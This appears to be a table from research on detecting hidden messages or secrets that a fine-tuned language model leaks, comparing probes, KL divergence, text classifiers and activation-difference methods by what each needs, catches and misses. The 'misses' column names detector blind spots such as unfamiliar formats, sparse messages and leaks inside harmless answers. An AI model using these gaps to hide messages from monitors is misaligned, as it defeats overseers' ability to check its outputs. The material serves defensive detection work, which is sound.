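| Bit or embedding probe | Activations of both models, test secrets in the right format, and for the bit probe the letter code | A secret that is easier to read than in the base model | Secrets in a format the defender didn't try, or that a linear probe can't read |
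| KL divergence and perplexity | Token probabilities from both models | A change in the model's predictions | Whether the change has anything to do with a secret |
| Text classifier | The suspect's text and labelled examples of hidden messages | Text that resembles known hiding methods | Sparse messages and unfamiliar methods |
| Behaviour probe | Activations and labelled examples, preferably from many fine-tuned copies | Harmful or deceptive behaviour | A leak in a harmless and helpful answer |
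| Average activation difference | Activations of both models on ordinary text | The subject of narrow training | The secret itself, and perhaps any trace after mixed training |
| Recovery of withheld knowledge | Activations, or control over the start of the model's reply | Facts that the model learned in training | Secrets that come from the prompt |
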